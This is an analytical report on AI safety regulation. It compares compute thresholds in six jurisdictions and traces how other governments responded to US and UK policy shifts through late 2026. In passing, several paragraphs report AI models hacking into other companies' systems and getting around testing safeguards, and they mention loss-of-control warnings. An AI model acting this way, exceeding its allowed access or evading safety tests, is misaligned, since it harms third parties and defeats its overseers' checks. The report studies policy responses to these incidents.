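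South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT said it set its compute threshold at 10²⁶ in light of technological advances and foreign regulation, and it named the American standard. An attachment to its announcement lists the EU's 10²⁵ beside California's 10²⁶, so the ministry knew of both numbers and chose the one that covers fewer models. It also said it had put promoting AI ahead of regulating it. The number is good evidence of borrowing, but the ministry seems to have chosen it more out of concern for Korean industry than admiration for California's approach.

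The English version of the Korean announcement also misstates the threshold as operations "per second", which is a speed. The law means the total number of operations used in training, and no computer comes close to 10²⁶ operations a second. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* repeats the error. If a third country's law sets a limit in operations per second, its drafters probably relied on an English account of the Korean rules.

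The EU's lower threshold has a separate origin. When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the Commission explained that 10²⁵ would catch the most advanced models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The American threshold was ten times higher and meant for the next generation.

Americans are now debating a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticized it in November 2026 as a burden on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Its proponents may have borrowed the EU's number, or they may have chosen the same one because models need less computation than lawmakers expected.

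Definitions of harm can spread in the same way. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A leaked Anthropic proposal for a federal power to block dangerous models uses the same two figures, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic is based in California and already has to comply with SB 53, so it had an obvious reason to reuse a definition it knew.

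### One model under six laws

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, including all fine-tuning, and offers it to the public as a chatbot in all six places. This amount of compute is three times the EU's threshold and less than a third of the other thresholds.

| Jurisdiction | Compute threshold | What follows for the model |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10²⁵ | The law presumes a systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents |
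| South Korea | 10²⁶ | No frontier safety duties; users must still be told that they are dealing with AI |
| Japan | None | No duty to test |
| China | None | Security assessment and registration, if the chatbot could shape public opinion |
| California | Above 10²⁶ | No SB 53 report on this model, however rich the company is |
| New York | Above 10²⁶ | No frontier duties for this model |

The same product therefore has to pass an evaluation for dangerous abilities in only one of the six. In China, it would undergo a test that also applies to models a thousand times smaller.

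A model's legal status can change after it is first trained. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that California's total includes the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes. If the company later used another 8 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model would become a frontier model in California.

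A provider can contest the EU's presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, based on other criteria that include the model's abilities, its training data and how many people and businesses use it.

### Whether 10²⁶ still finds the most capable models

A compute threshold works only as long as dangerous models need more computation than harmless ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that the American and Korean threshold of 10²⁶ operations is becoming worse at separating the two. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

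Those Claude models are below California's 10²⁶ threshold even on the count that SB 53 uses, which includes later training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, and quotes Kaplan's page as adding that many of the models used "considerably less".

If even one of Anthropic's models is above the threshold, SB 53 still requires the company to publish a safety plan and follow it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule this out, because the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶. But the law requires a report only on the release of a frontier model, so a new Claude below the threshold would not need one, even if it were the most capable model available. Anthropic might publish a report anyway, as it did before the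 law existed. A competitor with the same revenue that kept all its models under 10²⁶ would have no duties under SB 53.

A few days before Kaplan's article, Sacks gave a very different estimate of around 10²⁷ operations for the leading models. That may be right for some companies' largest models, but it can't be right for most Claude models. A legislator who relied on it would set the threshold far too high.

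The gap is likely to grow. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations this year, well above both thresholds, would take 10²⁶ next year and less than 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A model with that ability would then fall below even the EU's lower threshold.

The laws differ in how well they can cope with this. The EU can designate a smaller model. South Korea's decree also uses risk criteria, but a model must meet them in addition to the compute threshold, so they can exempt a large model but not catch a small one. China's rules don't depend on size. In California, a model below 10²⁶ cannot count as a frontier model. The legislature anticipated the problem, since the text of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic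 risks.

California's remedy is an annual review, in which the state's technology department can recommend new definitions. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must take account of similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. It could follow the EU and recommend 10²⁵, but the legislature would have to adopt the change. The EU's threshold would then have spread to California through a process set out in California's own law.

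A drawback of lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations is that it also brings in companies well behind the leaders. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations was among the largest in the world when the EU chose its threshold, but is unremarkable now. Critics disliked such thresholds even before Kaplan's disclosure. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) called the Korean threshold a blunt obligation and argued for judging how systems perform. That is reasonable in principle, but it requires testing, and a threshold is an easy way to decide which models to test first. The EU's design is probably better, because companies must notify officials of models above the threshold, and officials can exempt some of those models or add others that fall below it.

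Another possibility is to measure what a model has learned. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan sees advantages in this measure but points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of how to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in ability. California's compute count is better in this respect because it includes the later training.

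### Recent laws and bills elsewhere

Beyond these six jurisdictions, governments have been more willing to regulate uses of AI than to require tests of the most capable models. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires checks on high-risk systems before anyone uses them. Kazakhstan's, in force since January 2026, sorts systems by risk, bans some uses and requires labels on AI-generated content. Both resemble the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover particular products and uses. Neither appears to use a compute threshold, so thresholds can't be used to trace which laws their drafters drew on.

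Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that comes closer. It would require developers of general-purpose systems with systemic risk to document their tests before release, with fines of up to 50 million reais or 2 per cent of turnover. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term for this class of model, and it is unusual enough to suggest that the senators' advisers had read the AI Act. The bill leaves out the Act's numerical threshold, so the law would go out of date less easily, but a developer couldn't tell from the text alone whether it was covered.

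### Whether importing countries need such laws

Schwab and colleagues found few rules outside Europe that address catastrophic dangers and apply before a model's release. A simple explanation is that few countries have a company that trains frontier models, so in most countries a duty to evaluate them would apply to no domestic company. A foreign developer that disliked the rules could refuse to sell in a small country, leaving its citizens with worse products and no more safety. On this view, even a government that takes the dangers seriously does better to rely on the rules in the EU and California.

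The strongest evidence against it is that several of the places with such laws are mainly customers for AI models. The EU has few frontier developers, and its law applies to anyone who sells a model there. South Korea's law also covers foreign conduct that affects the Korean market. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to deal with the Korean rules before they launch a product. Foreign companies above a certain size must also appoint an agent in the country, so the government has someone to contact even if the developer has no office there. One of the size tests in the draft decree was a million Korean users a day.

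These are large or rich markets, though, and a smaller country can't expect the same deference. Suppose a developer earns €4 million a year in a country that demands its own tests, and the tests would cost €6 million. The developer will leave. If the country instead accepts the evaluation the developer has already done for the EU, compliance costs almost nothing and the developer has no reason to leave. The Brussels effect could spread a duty in this way without spreading the expertise behind it. Others would have designed the report the country receives and chosen the risks it covers, and it might include no tests in the country's own languages.

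A government can also set conditions as a customer, which requires no new law. A health ministry buying a chatbot can require the supplier to hand over its test results, allow an outside test and fix any serious fault before the final payment. A single contract would then cover all four duties. It could apply to models of any size, including one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which falls below the thresholds in California and South Korea. But the protection would extend only to what the government buys, and most people use chatbots the government didn't buy.

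Neither kind of condition works well for open-weight models, because a ministry that downloads one has no seller to bargain with. Many sovereign models are adapted from open-weight models, so the duty to evaluate them has to fall on whoever adapts them, usually a domestic company or university working with public money. A government that says it has no frontier developer to regulate may still be funding a model that nobody is legally required to test.

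## What followers do when the leading states change course

Safety provisions that governments adopted only to please or imitate a leading state should fade once that state loses interest, while those that officials find useful should last. Both the United States and Britain have changed how they talk about AI safety since early 2025, so researchers can look at what the countries that followed them did next.

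The test works only if the leaders stopped doing something. If they changed a name and carried on with the same work, a follower that also carries on may still be copying them.

### What the leaders dropped

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day in office. This ended the requirement that developers report their largest models to the federal government.

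In February the American and British governments both declined to sign the Paris summit statement, but for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and said too little about national security. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Three more bodies then lost the word "safety":

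| Body | New name | Tasks before | Tasks after | Work since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Evaluating advanced models | Much the same, with more on crime and less on bias | Evaluating the latest models in October 2026 |
| American institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | Evaluating advanced models and writing safety guidance | Security guidelines and help with voluntary standards | Draft guidance on benchmarks; evaluations of Chinese models |
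| International network | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, December 2025 | Cooperation between safety institutes | Methods for measuring and evaluating AI | Shared evaluation practices |
| American consortium of outside organisations | NIST AI Consortium, May 2026 | Supporting the American institute | Measurement, innovation and adoption | Six task groups |

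The British institute changed least. Ministers gave it a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But in October 2026 its scientists were evaluating the newest models after work with developers and the American government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In November its directors warned the prime minister that people might lose control of AI, which is a safety problem in the older sense because it doesn't require an attacker.

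The American institute kept its function but changed its purpose. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the renamed centre with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before the centre had that name, so NIST evidently considers them the same body. The centre now says its aims in the network are to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". In late 2024 the institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, jointly with its British counterpart. Its best-known publication under the new name is a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This suggests a shift in focus towards foreign models, though the centre could also be testing American models without publishing the results.

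The consortium's new description has the same emphasis, including on promoting American technology. But according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), one of its six task groups covers chemical and biological security and another covers bias in generative AI.

All ten members stayed in the network when it changed its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also suited the US government, which had already dropped the word "safety" at home.

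None of the announcements from NIST, ANSI or the network gives staff numbers, so staff cuts could easily go unnoticed. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, four months before the renaming. Still, the names seem to have changed more than the work. The clearest loss was the federal reporting duty, which few other countries had copied.

### Followers in 2025

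The best period for the test is from January 2025 to early 2026, after the American government changed course but before AI models broke into outside companies' systems and gave every government a new reason to worry.

Governments continued to introduce safety provisions after the American repeal in January 2025. Kenya's government promised an institute in March, and the EU's duties for the most advanced models took effect in August. Australia's government announced an AI Safety Institute in November. South Korea's law came into force in January 2026, though its parliament had passed it in December 2024, before Trump took office. Germany's institute followed in June 2026, when officials already knew what Anthropic's Mythos model could do.

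Australia is the most useful case because it is a close American ally, yet it chose a name for its institute that Washington had just abandoned. A government that was only following the United States probably would not have chosen that name. But Australia had signed the Seoul statement in 2024 and belonged to the network without having an institute, so its officials had an earlier commitment to meet. They could also still look to Britain, whose institute remained active under its new name.

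Followers did not copy the new labels either. South Korea's institute kept "safety" in its name, Kenya's government wants the word in the name of its planned institute, and Germany's institute uses both "safety" and "security". A name is very easy to change, so one would expect an imitator to copy it first. This counts against the idea that these governments simply imitate Washington.

The EU did retreat on one part of its law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. Most would be delayed by up to 16 months. The Commission said this was because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, but the American government and many European companies had also been complaining about EU technology rules.

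The Commission's proposal fits worries about European industry better than it fits American pressure. It helped makers and users of high-risk systems, many of them European. The Commission left in place the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which fall mostly on American companies, and gained its power to enforce them on schedule. If American pressure had been the main cause, the Commission would probably have eased those duties first.

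### The White House Accord

By the autumn of 2026 the American government was asking for safety measures again. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding".

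OpenAI and Anthropic had by then reported that their models had hacked into other companies' systems. In the Accord, the companies promised to work to stop such hacking by their tools and to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The White House announced the Accord's first deadlines on 3 December. Each of the six companies is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

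These pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadlines and still have no audit results a year later. The Accord commits companies to less than the European Union requires, but to more than the federal government was asking of them in the spring of 2025. A follower waiting to see whether Washington had lost interest in safety for good would have waited only 20 months.

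Trump was much less encouraging abroad. On 19 November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has the same sentence with "globalist" in place of "robust". The difference matters to other governments because opposition to robust regulation would cover a demanding national law such as South Korea's, while opposition to globalist regulation would mainly target treaties and international bodies. The Accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so the American position may be less settled than either version suggests.

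While Trump rejected global AI regulation, China's president, Xi Jinping, called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A government that wanted a great power's approval for safety rules could therefore still get some from China.

### How other governments responded

No government is publicly known to have cut a safety institute or dropped an evaluation duty because of the speech, though a few weeks is too short a time to expect it. Governments did issue a series of statements on AI safety that autumn, and these resemble one another closely:

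| Date in 2026 | Text | Outside checks on models | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Mandatory testing | Shared reporting |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Auditors hired by the companies | No reporting duty announced |
| 9 November | Paris Call for AI safety and security | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Shared warnings |
| 23 November | UN secretary-general's remarks in Barbados | Independent ways to evaluate powerful systems | More openness about incidents and near misses |
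| 30 November | British principles for the G20 | Independent experts who check developers | Quick reporting by developers |

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the September call. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries were part of the launch. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission. The leaders also suggested a UN-backed body to oversee the most advanced models, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

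The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) came out in September, eight days before the Accord, so it can't be a reply to it. It also went further than the Accord by calling for mandatory testing. The two are probably similar because both respond to the same event, much as ChatGPT's release may have prompted several governments at once. The call refers to capable AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities, and the Accord's promise about hacking concerns the same kind of incident.

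The French government's language has changed since it called its 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) has "safety" in its title, though its opening line also calls for AI to be "useful, and widely available to all". *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies joined in the pledges.

The Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados shows what smaller countries want in return. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Participants supported an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips and more investment in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit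 ended four days after Trump's speech, but its organisers must have planned it well before then, so it suggests persistence more than defiance.

Although Singapore depends on American chips, its government had proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety by the end of September, according to a headline in The Straits Times. If the American president opposes "globalist" regulation, he presumably means something like a UN convention. Singapore may now find its dependence harder to ignore. In November, about six weeks after the proposal, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data centre operators in Singapore and four other countries to obtain an American licence before supplying advanced chips to customers there, Business Standard reports.

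These texts mention safety provisions, but none of them requires a government to pay for a test or act on the result.

### Britain's second turn

Britain's government went further than most in November 2026. Its AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who published the letter the next day. The institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that they believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

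Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments whose institutes exist in name but have few evaluators. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that the latest budget provides £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-based cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It does not break down the total, but even if testing received only a fifth, that would match the £100 million with which the institute began.

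The letter does not prove that the institute can change a decision. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that his intervention had come partly from the institute, but he also credited conversations with AI companies and other leaders, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and a committee of MPs had set out many of the same principles two weeks before. The letter arrived one day before the announcement, so it can hardly have produced the whole plan, though the institute's earlier briefings may have mattered more.

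The institute's survival is better evidence that it has become established. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, and it has outlasted two changes of prime minister. Burnham, from the rival Labour Party, praised Sunak for establishing it and called it a "global asset". If it had existed only to advertise Sunak's summit, the next prime minister could easily have closed it.

British law has moved more slowly than the institute. In October the government said it would consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and whether rules for essential services should cover loss of control. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that by December the government was putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from MPs. The institute therefore still depends on what companies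 choose to show. The MP Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence.

Waiting for international agreement gives other governments a say in British policy, including the two that matter most, the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Burnham's plan needs both. He seems to know this, since he described his principles as a start on "global guardrails" and credited the word "guardrails" to Trump. Other countries may find the British version easier to accept for the same reason, but a compact that Washington would sign could closely resemble the Accord.

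### Other reasons for provisions to last

The incidents of 2026 make it hard to interpret a government's decision to keep its AI evaluators. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. Either way, a government under attack has a reason to keep its evaluators even if they had achieved little before.

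Comparing governments within the same year could help separate the causes. If the institutes persisted because of the incidents, governments whose own ministries or companies were attacked should have strengthened their institutes more than other governments did. If the institutes persisted because they were already established, the difference should be small.

Survival by itself is also weak evidence that an institute has taken hold. Suppose an institute that has taken hold has a 95 per cent chance of surviving a budget round, a decorative one has an 80 per cent chance, and an observer initially thinks the two equally likely. After one round, the chance that a surviving institute has taken hold is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54 per cent. After three rounds, it is still only 63 per cent.

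An unwelcome finding would be much stronger evidence. If 30 per cent of the institutes that have taken hold publish one in a given year, and only 5 per cent of decorative ones do, one such finding raises the chance that an institute has taken hold from 50 to 86 per cent. The British letter is alarming, but it probably doesn't count as unwelcome, because the prime minister asked the institute to publish it and used it to support his plans.

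Many institutes haven't yet faced a real decision about their future. Britain's has been promised funding until 2030. Canada's has a five-year budget from 2024, before Trump returned to office, so it could last until about 2029 without a new decision.
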